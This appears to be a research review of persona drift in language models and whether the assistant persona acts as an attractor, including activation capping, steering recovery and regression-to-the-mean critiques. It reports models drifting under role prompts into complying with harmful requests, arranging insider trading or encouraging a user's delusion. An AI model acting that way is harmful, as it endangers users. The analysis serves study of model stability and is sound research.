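Here s(t) is the effect of the latest message and e(t) is noise that is independent from one reply to the next. If x is scaled to have a variance of 1 and messages explain 65 percent of that variance, then s has a variance of 0.65 and e has a variance of 0.35. Users tend to stay on a subject, so let the effects of successive messages have a correlation of 0.5. Their covariance is then 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325.

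The change between two replies is

x(t) − x(t−1) = s(t) − s(t−1) + e(t) − e(t−1)

The message terms contribute 0.65 + 0.65 − 2 × 0.325 = 0.65 to its variance, and the noise terms contribute 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70, for a total of 1.35. The covariance between the latest message's effect and the change is 0.65 − 0.325 = 0.325. The expected R² for predicting the change from the latest message is therefore

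0.325² / (0.65 × 1.35) ≈ 0.12

This is close to the reported 0.10, even though the model has no memory. The change is hard to predict because it also depends on the previous message, which the regression leaves out, and because it contains the noise from two replies. A correlation of 0.56 would give exactly 0.10. Across the reported range of 0.53 to 0.77 for position, the correlation needed to give 0.10 runs from about 0.47 to 0.64.

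The calculation assumes that the embeddings capture the whole effect of a message and that this effect is linear. It also assumes that the latest message carries no information about the previous reply beyond what the correlation implies. The correlation of 0.5 is a guess, but it is plausible because the regression pooled all four domains, and someone who asks one coding question will usually ask another.

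A model with a pull back toward the assistant can match the same figures. Suppose 60 percent of each displacement remains at the next turn, as in the earlier example with f = 0.6, and the correlation between successive message effects is 0.78. If messages again explain 65 percent of the variance in position, they explain 12 percent of the variance in the change. The two regressions therefore can't show whether the previous reply matters. They do count against a model in which each message adds an independent push to the persona's current position, because the latest message would then predict the change better than it predicts the position.

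Researchers would need to include the previous reply's position as a predictor, alongside the latest message, to distinguish the default model from the pull-back model. Even then, the result would be hard to interpret because, as Lu and colleagues point out, the message depends on the conversation so far. The simulated user read each reply before writing the next message. Suppose each reply depends only on the latest message and lands at 0.9 times its push, while the user's next message pushes at 0.8 times the position of that reply. A displacement of −4 then becomes about −2.9 one turn later, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The conversation behaves like the pull-back model with f = 0.72, but only because the user is responding to the language model. Changing the earlier history while keeping the latest message the same would remove this ambiguity.

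### Signs of carry-over

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model's position on one turn predicts its behaviour on the next. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening turns, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied on the second turn. The correlation ranged from 0.39 to 0.52 across models, so position on the first turn accounts for about 15 to 27 percent of the variance in compliance.

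This experiment is weak evidence that one reply influences the next. The role was in the system prompt, which apparently stayed in the context for the second turn, so it could have caused both the persona's first position and the later compliance. The type of role also mattered, since the "demon" complied more often than the "angel" even though both were about equally far from the assistant. To test whether the first reply influences the second, an experimenter would have to remove the role prompt after the first reply and leave only that reply in the context.

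The paper uses the word "attractor" for the assistant only once, about a single conversation. The first message told Qwen to play an information broker who arranges insider trading, and Qwen's position dropped. It fell further when the user asked about the character's background, but rose when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough requests for explanations, Qwen's position was back in the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. Lu and colleagues say this demonstrates an "Assistant attractor".

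Qwen recovered while the role-play instruction was still in the transcript, so the recovery can't be explained by the instruction dropping out. But Qwen recovered after the user asked for the kind of help that keeps a model in its assistant role. A default that responds to the latest message would also recover at that point, and so would a model that accumulates evidence about who is speaking. The evidence for an attractor would be stronger if Qwen recovered while the user's messages were neutral or still favoured the broker.

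### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues developed a method to hold a model near the assistant, which they call activation capping. At each chosen layer, it applies this rule to every token:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis, and τ is a threshold. Suppose τ is 10. If the position is 12, then ⟨h, v⟩ − τ is 2, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. If the position is 4, the minimum is −6, so the rule adds 6 units of v and brings the position up to 10. *Social Priors* (2026), which reuses the method on fine-tuned versions of Qwen, describes the rule as approximately a lower bound on the position.

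The correction grows with the displacement, so it is a restoring force, but the researchers added it in code and it acts in only one direction. They set the threshold at the 25th percentile of positions in a large set of sample replies, which they say is close to the assistant's typical value. Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so they capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and sixteen of Llama's 80.

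They then replayed some of the most troubling conversations with the cap on and the user's messages unchanged, so a calmer user couldn't explain any improvement. In one, a user gradually became convinced they were uncovering a new theory of AI sentience. The uncapped Qwen encouraged this, even when the user mentioned their family was worried, and its position stayed low. With the cap, it hedged and responded more cautiously.

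Capping has less effect on behaviour that doesn't depend much on the axis. *Social Priors* trained models on different descriptions of AI users, and all the models moved away from the assistant end of the axis. Capping their position left them just as likely to endorse the beliefs they had learned in training. Moving a model back to its usual position on the axis apparently doesn't always restore its usual behaviour.

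*The Assistant Axis* concludes in its abstract that post-training steers models toward a region of persona space "but only loosely tethers them to it". The drift results support the claim that a model can easily leave that region, but they don't establish that anything pulls it back, as a tether would. A model could drift under steady pressure whether the restoring force was weak or absent, and capping would limit drift in either case. A more direct test would **briefly** displace the activations, stop, and see whether the model returns to the region.

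### Assigned personas that fade

If the assistant is an attractor, a model told to be someone else might slip back into being the assistant. *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of how such instructions lose their effect. The researchers had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, an older Meta model, talk to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts. Some prompts described a character, such as a mother who loves her children, while many others set a rule, such as "Always reply in French." At each round, the researchers replaced the user's message with a fixed test question and scored the answer with a short program. For the French rule, the program estimated how much of the answer was in French.

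In 200 conversations between randomly paired personas, the models increasingly failed to follow their instructions. The score of gpt-3.5-turbo-16k also fell by about 10 percent. The LLaMA model gradually took on its partner's persona as well, so it wasn't simply going back to being an assistant. It seems to have been copying the text in front of it.

Li and colleagues removed the partner's system prompt to check whether the partner's persona was causing the decline, and the decline persisted. But the partner then spoke as the default assistant, so the model would have moved in the same direction whether it was copying its partner or returning to its own default. The scores also measured only whether the model followed its instruction, and a model told to reply in French can stop doing so without becoming more like an assistant.

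Li and colleagues suggest that attention decay causes persona drift. To compute the next token, a language model takes weighted averages of information from earlier tokens, and the weights, known as attention, add up to 1. Li and colleagues tracked the share of attention that went to the system prompt in one part of a smaller LLaMA model. It stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Their explanation, derived for a much simplified model, is that a model's own text stays close in content to what came before, while a user's text introduces new content that competes with the prompt.

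If this is correct, the return is washout. The system prompt is the push, and it weakens even though its text is still in the context. Suppose an instruction first moves a model to −4, and its influence halves each turn. The position goes from −4 to −2 to −1, as in the pull-back model with f = 0.5. But here the return depends only on how much influence the instruction still has, and the model ends up at its default because nothing else is pushing it.

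Li and colleagues treat the link to attention as a hypothesis, since the measurements show only that the two declines occur together. They tested a remedy that raises the prompt's share of attention to a power below 1. With a power of 0.5, for example, a share of 4 percent becomes 20 percent. This helped the model keep its persona but somewhat lowered its accuracy on general knowledge questions. The result shows that more attention to an instruction improves compliance, but that could be true whatever caused the decline. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), which reviews later work, still describes attention decay as a hypothesis. It cites a study by Yan and colleagues in which models forgot a user's constraints over many turns and eventually went back to their default responses.

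In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, to seven more recent models and put more than 100 preset messages to each. Some conversations were interviews about the character's life. In others, the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe. Because the messages were preset, the model had no other persona to copy, and no user could react to its replies.

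The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, but faster when the user wanted ordinary help. On a personality questionnaire, the models became less like their characters and more like the same models with no persona. The rate at which they refused harmful requests also moved toward the rate without a persona. The longest conversation for each model fitted within its context window, so the persona instruction stayed in context throughout. This is much better evidence of a return to the assistant than the LLaMA result.

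A recipe request is a cue for an assistant, so if the assistant is a default, we would expect the character to fade faster in those conversations, as it did. The interviews are harder to explain, because both the questions and the model's own earlier answers favoured the character. If a model simply added up evidence about who is speaking, the character should have become more secure. A pull toward the assistant could explain the decline, but so could the instruction to play the character losing influence as the conversation grows. Refusals of harmless requests did not move toward the assistant in the interviews. Models with a persona started out refusing more of these requests than the same models without one, and they refused more often as the interviews went on.

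In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) removed the persona prompt but kept the conversation history. The study began with a fault in an always-on agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The software supplied Paul's persona prompt only on the first turn of a session, so on later turns the model had the full history but no instruction to be Paul. When Fraile Navarro supplied the prompt on every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. When he supplied it only on the first, 37 of 40 failed after automated check-in messages, for instance by referring to Paul as someone else. One check-in was enough to cause a failure, and fifteen had no worse effect. Supplying the prompt again partway through a conversation restored the persona in all five trials.

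This is close to what we would expect from a default, since the persona came and went with the instruction. The one apparent exception was a set of 20 sessions in which the agent had a conversation rich in Paul's character with a person before the prompt disappeared. It showed no obvious break in any of them. Its own earlier replies may have helped to sustain the persona, as the evidence-accumulation model would predict. But an agent can lose its persona without an obvious break. In another test, ten agents without the prompt chatted normally, and all ten said they were Claude when asked directly.

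Fraile Navarro interprets the return to Claude as a return to the model's trained default. However, the software's own long system prompt remained after Paul's was gone, so the agents may have been following that prompt as well as their training.

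## Bounded drift as restoring force or as regression to the mean

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's drift from an instruction levelled off as the conversation grew. If the instruction had kept losing influence, the drift should have increased with every turn. The paper attributes the levelling off to restoring forces, based partly on a regression. A restoring force would produce the kind of slope the regression found, but so would a series of independent random numbers, to within a small difference.

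The drift in this study is away from a task, not from the assistant persona, and in one of the two experiments the models played customers. Even proof of a restoring force would therefore not show that the assistant persona is an attractor. The study is still relevant because its regression is an obvious way to analyse persona scores too.

### Measuring divergence from GPT-4.1

Dongre and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as their standard for keeping to a goal. It read the same conversation as the model under test, along with the user's original goal. At each turn, they compared the probabilities the two models gave to possible next tokens, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

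D = Σ q(y) · log(q(y) / p(y))

Here q(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to token y, p(y) is GPT-4.1's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the tested model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If GPT-4.1 gives the same probabilities, D is 0. If it gives each token 0.5, D is about 0.37, and if it gives them 0.1 and 0.9, D is about 1.76. D has no upper limit, because p(y) can be arbitrarily close to zero.

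A flat D doesn't prove that a model has stopped drifting, since a conversation could make both models drift together. As a separate check, another OpenAI model, o1, rated from 1 to 5 how well each simulated customer's reply fitted the goal.

The first experiment was an eight-turn rewriting task. At every turn, the model had to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and in 100 to 200 words. The user asked for something slightly more conversational at turn 2 and a personal anecdote at turn 3, and later requests conflicted with the rules even more. D fluctuated around a different level for each model, and its running average settled near 15.0 for Llama-3.1-70B and 17.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. But the running average of any series of independent draws with a fixed mean also settles, so this isn't evidence of a restoring force.

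The second experiment used τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. The tested model played a customer with a set profile and goal, such as booking a direct flight. In one example of drift, the model gave the customer's date of birth despite instructions to withhold it. The researchers kept the service agent's replies fixed, so a model's drift could not affect its later input through those replies. Average divergence was between 5.8 and 6.9 for the three models and stayed within a fairly narrow range from early to late turns. The ratings from o1 held steady or improved slightly.

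In other τ-bench runs, the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. These reminders lowered the average divergence by 7.5 percent for Llama 8B, 6.5 percent for Qwen 2 7B and 11.8 percent for Llama 70B. Ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4. The averages include the turns before the first reminder, so the effect afterwards was presumably larger. The paper also reports bigger reductions, such as from 0.42 to 0.29 for Llama 8B, but those divergences are less than a tenth of the τ-bench averages and are hard to reconcile with them.

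### The recurrence and the slope test

Dongre and colleagues describe the path of D with a recurrence:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

The function g is the systematic change at the current level of divergence, D; η is bounded noise, and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g is negative when D is high and positive when D is low, D hovers around an equilibrium, D*, where the expected change is zero. From this, the paper derives a bound in which the distance from D* is multiplied by λ each turn until only noise is left. λ corresponds to f, the share of a displacement that remains after each turn in the pull-back model. The derivation assumes that λ is between 0 and 1, so it describes what a restoring force would do but gives no evidence that one exists.

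The evidence has to come from the regression, which relates each change in D to the level before it:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t) + noise

Dongre and colleagues interpret a negative b as a restoring force. They estimate the equilibrium as −a/b, the level at which the predicted change is zero. In the pull-back model b equals f − 1, so f = 0.6 gives a slope of −0.4. A process that carries nothing over from one turn to the next has f = 0 and a steeper slope of −1.

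### What independent draws give

The average roll of a die is 3.5, so after a 6 the next roll is on average 2.5 lower, and after a 1 it is on average 2.5 higher. If we regress the change on the current roll, we get a slope of −1 and an "equilibrium" of 3.5, although nothing pulls the die toward 3.5.

The same holds for any series of independent draws around a fixed level μ. Write D(t) = μ + e(t), where the noise e has variance σ² and each draw is independent of the last. The change is then e(t+1) − e(t), and its variance is 2σ². Its covariance with D(t) is −σ², because e(t) enters the change with a minus sign. So

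slope = −σ²/σ² = −1

correlation = −σ²/(σ · √2σ) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71

R² = 0.5

The average change is zero, so a = μ and −a/b = μ. The estimated equilibrium is just the mean.

Medical statisticians know the problem from studies of whether patients with high initial readings improve more. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, give the same correlation of −1/√2 for two independent measurements with equal variance. They call the cause mathematical coupling, because the first measurement is part of both quantities being compared.

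Kelly and Price (2005) give the general case in *Correcting for Regression to the Mean in Behavior and Ecology*. If successive values have the same variance and a correlation of r, regressing change on initial value gives a slope of −(1 − r) and a correlation of −√((1 − r)/2). With r = 0.6, the slope is −0.4 and R² is 0.2. A gradual return thus gives a flatter line and a worse fit than independent noise (r = 0) does, so a high R² in this regression is not evidence of a restoring force.

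The table compares the published fits with the values for independent draws. Dongre and colleagues did not make this comparison, which is calculated here from their study's figures. The fitted levels suggest that the data came from the rewriting task, where divergence was much higher than in τ-bench.

| Series | Slope b | R² | Share of a displacement left after one turn (1 + b) | Fitted level −a/b |
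|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | the mean |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.957 | 0.494 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1, reminders | −1.250 | 0.626 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 70B | −1.049 | 0.494 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 70B, reminders | −1.007 | 0.278 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 8B | −1.432 | 0.723 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 8B, reminders | −2.444 | 0.538 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

Without reminders, the results for GPT-4.1 and Llama 70B almost exactly match what independent draws would give. The GPT-4.1 rows are especially odd because they appear to compare the reference model with itself. That divergence should be about zero, and the paper reports it as below 0.05 over ten turns, yet the fitted level is 1.8. Whatever caused that variation, it shows up in the regression as a restoring force.

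The fitting method also nearly guarantees that the fitted level is close to the average. If a series begins and ends at the same value, least squares makes −a/b exactly equal to the average starting level, whatever the slope. The reminders did not always lower the fitted level. It rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 70B, although Dongre and colleagues describe a consistent downward shift.

### Seven points to a line

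Each of these lines seems to be based on only seven points. Eight turns give seven changes, and all six published rank correlations are multiples of 1/28, as they must be for seven pairs without ties.

Least squares makes slopes too steep in series this short. A common approximation for the bias is −(1 + 3f)/n, where n is the number of pairs. With seven pairs, independent draws would give an average slope of about −1.1, and the pull-back model with f = 0.6 would give about −0.8 instead of −0.4. A random walk, in which each value is the last one plus noise and nothing limits the drift, would give roughly −0.6, though its true slope is zero.

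The estimates are also imprecise. The usual regression formula, applied to seven points, gives a standard error of about 0.43 for GPT-4.1's slope without reminders and about 1.0 for Llama 8B's slope with them. All six slopes are within one and a half standard errors of −1. Dongre and colleagues resampled their conversations and found that the slope stayed below zero in every setting, but a process with no memory also has a negative slope.

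The slope of −2.444 for Llama 8B with reminders is also hard to take literally. It would mean that a divergence 1 above the fitted level is followed by one 1.44 below it, then 2.09 above, then 3.01 below. After seven turns, the gap would be about 13. A process with a slope between −2 and −1 overshoots the fitted level but still settles there, whereas below −2 the swings grow and the level is unstable. Dongre and colleagues report no such growing swings, so the slope is probably a product of the small sample.

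The last turn may explain part of this result. Every model's divergence shifted at turn 8, when the conflicting instructions had become impossible to reconcile. That turn enters the regression only as the end of the final change, never as a starting level, so one jump can change the slope of the fitted line. The other changes may not be random noise either, because each turn had its own instruction. A default that responded only to the latest message would give a slope near −1 whenever one message's effect didn't predict the next.

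### What the study supports

Dongre and colleagues argued against the view that drift must keep growing as a conversation gets longer. Their regression is more reasonable for that purpose, because steady growth and a random walk both have a true slope of zero. The flat τ-bench curves are stronger evidence than the slopes, and the steady ratings from o1 make it less likely that GPT-4.1 was simply drifting as well.

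They call the recurrence a "conceptual and mathematical lens" and don't claim that it fully describes all language models. They describe the bound as interpretive and acknowledge that another reference model could give different estimates.

The reminders show that restating a goal can bring a language model closer to it. Regression to the mean can't easily explain the difference, because the researchers fixed the reminder turns in advance and had runs without reminders for comparison. But all three models from the first section allow new text to change behaviour. In the default model a reminder is another push, and in the accumulation model it is more evidence. The data show bounded drift, but this test can't establish whether a restoring force limits it.

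### The same trap in ecology

Ecologists faced this problem when they tested whether animal populations regulate themselves. A population is density-dependent if its growth rate depends on its size, for example because crowded animals run short of food. An obvious test with yearly counts is to regress each year's growth on the population at the start of that year. On a logarithmic scale, growth is the change from one count to the next, so this is the same regression that Dongre and colleagues used.

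The test gives false positives too easily. *On Modeling Density‐Independent Population Change* (Brockelman and Fagen, 1972) cites several papers in which tests for regulation gave puzzling positive results on artificial populations whose growth didn't depend on density. Even annual rainfall totals can test positive for density dependence, although high rainfall in one year doesn't reduce rainfall in the next.

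Counting errors make false positives more common in tests for density dependence. If observers count too many animals one year, the population will seem to shrink the next. *Sampling-variance effects on detecting density dependence from temporal trends in natural populations* (1998) describes simulations of populations that followed a random walk. Three of the four tests gave false positives more often as the counting error grew. Errors in measuring a model's divergence or persona score would have the same effect.

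One response was to build tests with a better null hypothesis. Dennis and Taper (1994), in *Density Dependence in Time Series Observations of Natural Populations*, compared a density-dependent model with one in which the population grows, declines or wanders at random. Their parametric bootstrap simulates many series from the model without density dependence and checks how often they look as regulated as the real counts. This allows for the bias in short series. But independent draws don't fit the model without density dependence either, so a positive result can't separate regulation from a series with no memory.

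Outside influences that persist over time cause a different confusion. *Tests for Density-Dependence Revisited* notes that one widely discussed test, Bulmer's, is essentially a test of serial correlation. It can't distinguish density dependence from errors that are correlated from year to year, as they might be during a run of cold winters. A run of similar user messages could mislead someone analysing conversations in the same way. A slope clearly shallower than −1 would count against independent draws, but it could come from the user's persistence as easily as from the model's memory.

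Holyoak and Lawton (1993), in *Comment Arising from a Paper by Wolda and Dennis*, defended the tests as a guide to the long-term behaviour of populations, but accepted that they can't reveal what mechanism regulates them. Brook and Bradshaw (2006) thought it more direct to examine how birth and death rates change with density, though a survey of many species has to rely mostly on counts. The equivalent of this more direct approach for a language model would be to alter an earlier reply and measure the effect on the next one.

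Changes in spread can sometimes show whether bounded drift reflects a restoring force or regression to the mean. Kelly and Price reanalysed a study of 29 lines of hybrid fruit flies, which had measured mating success at generations 5 and 24. The correlation between initial success and later change was −0.78 in females and −0.85 in males. These correlations are similar, but the variance among the male lines had also fallen significantly, by 67 percent, so those lines had converged. The female results were compatible with regression to the mean alone.

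This check fails once a process has settled, because its spread then stays the same. Kelly and Price make this point about tropical forests, where plots with few trees of a species tended to gain more new ones than plots with many. They argue that this pattern can't establish density dependence in a forest at equilibrium. Divergence that has levelled off has the same problem.

### Displacements that the experimenter imposes

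Kelly and Price prefer to deal with regression to the mean by using a control group. For conversations, researchers would choose in advance which runs to push, at which turn and how hard, and pair each with an unpushed run that receives the same user messages. Regression to the mean would then affect both groups alike, as would any jump that a particular message causes, like the one at turn 8.

They also need to follow the gap between the groups for several turns. *Weak signals, strong debates* (2024) defines density dependence by the short-term relation between population size and growth, and regulation by the long-run rate of return to equilibrium. The two are equivalent in the simplest models, where each value depends only on the one before it, but not in general. A language model might recover half of a displacement in one turn and then drift away again.

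The τ-bench reminders come close to this design. Divergence dropped at once for most models and in some cases rose again later. The rise could be a return to the previous level, or it could be a default responding to newer messages after the reminder lost influence. A better experiment would push the model away from its goal, as Kaplanski did by injecting foreign text into recursive loops, and then send only neutral messages while the text that pushed it stayed in the context. If something pulls the model back toward its goal, the gap would narrow over several turns, rather than close at once or last as long as the text influences the model.

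## Recovery from activation steering

A chat model sometimes abandons an irrelevant subject and returns to the user's question while researchers are still steering its activations toward that subject. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. The steering never stops during the experiment, so the return can't be washout. But the model seems to detect the error largely from the text it has already written, and it returns to the task in the prompt, which is different from the assistant persona.

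### A push on every token

As a model processes a token, its activation passes through a series of layers, and each layer changes it a little. Activation steering works at one of these layers. Unlike activation capping, it adds the same amount every time:

h ← h + b·d

Here h is the activation, d the chosen direction and b the strength.

McKenzie and colleagues took most of their directions from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few for any one token. Many features are active mainly when the text concerns one recognisable subject, such as cooking terms, and boosting such a feature makes the model write about that subject.

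The prompts were 38 practical questions, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet. For each trial, the researchers picked a feature unrelated to the question and boosted it on every token of the reply. They set the strength separately for each feature, aiming for an average score of 30 out of 100 on the model's first attempt. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored the attempts and counted a second one only if the reply explicitly started over, with words such as "Wait, that's not right".

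Llama-3.3-70B started over and improved in 3.8 percent of 4,877 replies. The other four models, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Gemma 2, did so in less than 1 percent. Without steering, the researchers found no restarts in 7,892 trials. In one example, they asked Llama how to calculate probability while boosting a feature for body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability. The score rose from 0 to 75, although the second attempt included a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

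None of the three models from the first section, in its simplest form, predicts this. A default stays displaced as long as the push lasts. In the pull-back model with f = 0.6, a steady push of −1 leaves x at −2.5, so the restoring force limits the displacement but doesn't undo it. Accumulated evidence should take the text further off topic, since each off-topic sentence makes another more likely. A process with two basins and enough noise could jump back, and first attempts did tend to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed, which is consistent with two basins.

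The share of restarts that improve on the first attempt can't show that anything pulls the reply toward the question. Llama restarted in 7.4 percent of replies, and about half of those restarts scored higher than the first attempt. If a restart were another draw from the same distribution, the second score would also be higher about half the time. Ties would lower that figure, and a tendency to restart after bad attempts would raise it.

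### Noticing the mistake

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether the model needs to detect the steering in order to recover. They gave an unsteered Llama the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic replies as the start of its own answer. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 percent of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95 percent of those corrections succeeded. On the same questions, the steered model restarted in only 2 to 3 percent of cases, and about half of those corrections succeeded.

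An unsteered model has no steering to detect, so the off-topic text alone must be enough to prompt a restart. Steering seems to make recovery rarer and less successful. The size of this effect is uncertain because the researchers chose questions that had produced long off-topic replies, which left out cases where the steered model corrected itself early. A default can still explain the restarts, because an apology and a fresh start are a fairly likely continuation of a question followed by an irrelevant answer.

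Other work suggests that models can often recognise an error without acting on it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handle the same errors in their own output and in outside text, and found an average "blind spot" of 64.5 percent for errors in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" after the error often prompted a correction. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that models sometimes recover, unprompted, from errors inserted into their reasoning, but it warns that these errors may be artificially easy to spot because the model would rarely have written them. A paragraph on body positions in an answer about probability may be easy to spot for the same reason.

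### Staying on topic afterwards

The second control concerns what happens after the restart. Once a reply is back on topic, its recent sentences may be enough to keep it there. McKenzie and colleagues took 447 episodes in which Llama had recovered and scored continuations under steering in three conditions:

| Condition | Mean score |
|---|---|
| No on-topic opening | 8.7 |
| An on-topic opening written without steering, as long as the text after the restart | 30.4 |
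| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic opening raised the score by about 22 points, and the model's own recovery raised it by about 46. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for roughly half of the recovered quality.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest several explanations for the other half. The model's own correction may be better context than an ordinary on-topic paragraph because it explicitly labels the previous subject a mistake. The effect of adding "Wait" in *Self-Correction Bench* makes this plausible. The restart may also activate internal features that help keep the reply on topic. Or the model may use the steering itself as information about what to suppress.

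Some evidence counts against the last explanation, at least for smaller models. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, added directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and asked whether it had detected an injected thought. It appeared to succeed, but the injection had made it more likely to answer yes to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. It could identify which of ten sentences carried the injection up to 88 percent of the time when the injection was in an early layer, but beyond layer 8 it did no better than chance. McKenzie and colleagues steered the same model at layer 19. They also steered the 70B model, at layer 33 of 80, and that model may have abilities that the smaller one lacks.

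Hahami and colleagues attribute the decline partly to later layers weakening the injected direction. This is also a kind of recovery, but it happens within the processing of a single token. Constant steering adds the direction again at full strength at the next token, so weakening across layers doesn't imply that a reply will return to its subject.

The selection of episodes could also explain the other half. The researchers chose the 447 episodes because the model's final attempt had improved, but they did not require improvement in the continuations after the on-topic opening. Suppose 36 percent of all steered continuations score 85 and the rest score 0. The average is about 31, close to the result with the on-topic opening. If we keep only those that beat a first attempt scored at 0, the average becomes 85. Selection alone could then produce a larger gap than the one in the table. To remove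 this bias, researchers could cut each reply just after the restart phrase, generate several new steered continuations from that point, and keep them all.

### Strength and mechanism

McKenzie and colleagues also tested ten steering strengths, from well below to well above the level that gives an average first score of 30. The results give a rough idea of how far the model can be displaced and still recover. Restarts were most common just below that level, at 2.7 percent, and successful restarts peaked at 1.0 percent. Weak steering left little to correct, and strong steering led to repetitive nonsense.

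The drop at high strength could mark the edge of a basin, but it could also mean the model can no longer write coherently enough to correct itself. The counts are also small. With about 226 replies at each strength, 2.7 percent is six restarts and 1.0 percent is two successes. The paper also reports that 83 percent of restarts succeeded at a slightly weaker setting. That would take at least five successes out of six, which is hard to reconcile with a peak of about two successes.

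The evidence for a mechanism comes from switching features off. The researchers found 26 features whose activity differed between questions paired with the right answers and questions paired with shuffled ones. Setting these features to zero during steering cut the share of replies with more than one attempt by a quarter, from 7.4 to 5.5 percent. Switching off random features with similar activity had no such effect. On 20 new questions, successful recoveries fell from 12 in 239 replies to 9 in 238, but there were too few recoveries to confirm the result independently.

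These features seem to help produce restarts, but there is little sign that they keep a reply on topic from the beginning. If they did, removing them should have made first attempts worse, but the average first score barely changed, from 26.3 to 27.4. About half of the 26 features were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text. Some have labels such as "hesitation and uncertainty markers", so part of the effect of removing them may be that the model became less likely to write "wait".

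### The task or the persona

In every successful recovery in this experiment, the model returns to the user's question. That question stays in the context throughout, so the model could return to it without an attractor. Instructions can also change how often the model recovers. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama to stop and return to the subject whenever it noticed itself drifting, the share of its replies that restarted and improved rose from 3.8 to 14.8 percent.

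A model can change the subject without leaving the assistant persona. If it explains body positions to someone who asked about probability, it is answering badly, but it is still explaining something to a user. The researchers also tended to exclude features that might have changed the persona. Where features had labels, they dropped those below the median for concreteness, and they told the model rating the labels that conversational styles should generally score low. They did this because, they said, models struggle to recognise abstract steering as abnormal. If so, steering toward another character may be less likely to prompt a restart than steering toward cookery.

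How models behave after steering stops also suggests that recovery depends on what the text looks like. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered four models for only one to five tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt. This often kept much of the effect of steering the whole reply. In one example, they steered a single token toward refusal, and the model began with "Sorry" and kept refusing without further steering.

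Their mathematics tasks are a better test of whether a default pulls a reply back, because a model rereading its reply would recognise a paragraph about body positions as a mistake, but not a plain-text answer. The models seem to prefer putting a final answer in a box, a standard format in mathematics. A brief push toward plain text at the start still affected the answer's format after a long stretch of reasoning. If the usual format were a strong attractor, the effect should have faded by then.

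In these experiments, however, the steering can still affect later tokens, which can use the stored results from the steered token much as they would use an extra word in the prompt. Zhu and Zhu say they can't tell whether the effect persists through an altered internal state or through the text the model goes on to write.

### Correct and false answers

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, claims to have found attractors by changing activations in a different way. The paper argues that hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) form a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave, because a single intervention often turns a correct answer into a false one but rarely does the reverse.

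Akarlar gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, 61 openings and sampled 20 continuations of each. For 27 of the openings, the model produced at least two correct and two false answers. After "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", for instance, it sometimes wrote the correct answer, Naypyidaw, and sometimes Yangon. He then used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation from the same point in another. He patched one layer at a time at the first step after the runs diverged, with 24 trials per layer.

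Putting an activation from a false run into a correct one produced a false answer in 87.5 percent of trials at the most effective layer, and in 68.5 percent on average across all 28 layers. The reverse patch produced a correct answer in 33.3 percent of trials at its most effective layer and 16.0 percent on average. Akarlar interprets this asymmetry as evidence that there are two basins and that the false one is deeper.

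The asymmetry doesn't need two basins, or even a run that is committed to what it has already written. The study gives full results for each layer, including answers that were neither correct nor false. Averaging them, which Akarlar doesn't do for all three outcomes, gives the following:

| Run before patching | Ends correct | Ends false | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, given a correct activation | 16% | 67% | 17% |
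| Correct, given a false activation | 15% | 68% | 17% |

The two rows are almost identical, so whether a run started out correct or false made almost no difference, on average, to its answer after patching. We would expect this if each patched run were a fresh draw from a distribution in which false answers are about four times as common as correct ones. Correct runs would then usually turn false and false runs would rarely turn correct, even without a basin. If earlier text had fixed the runs' answers, more of the correct runs should have stayed correct.

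Akarlar's controls test only the correcting direction. On new samples without patching, the model was correct 10.4 percent of the time, which is compatible with the 15 to 16 percent in the table given the small samples. Corruption has no equivalent baseline, but false answers were already more common than correct ones in ordinary samples across all 27 openings (55 percent versus 32 percent).

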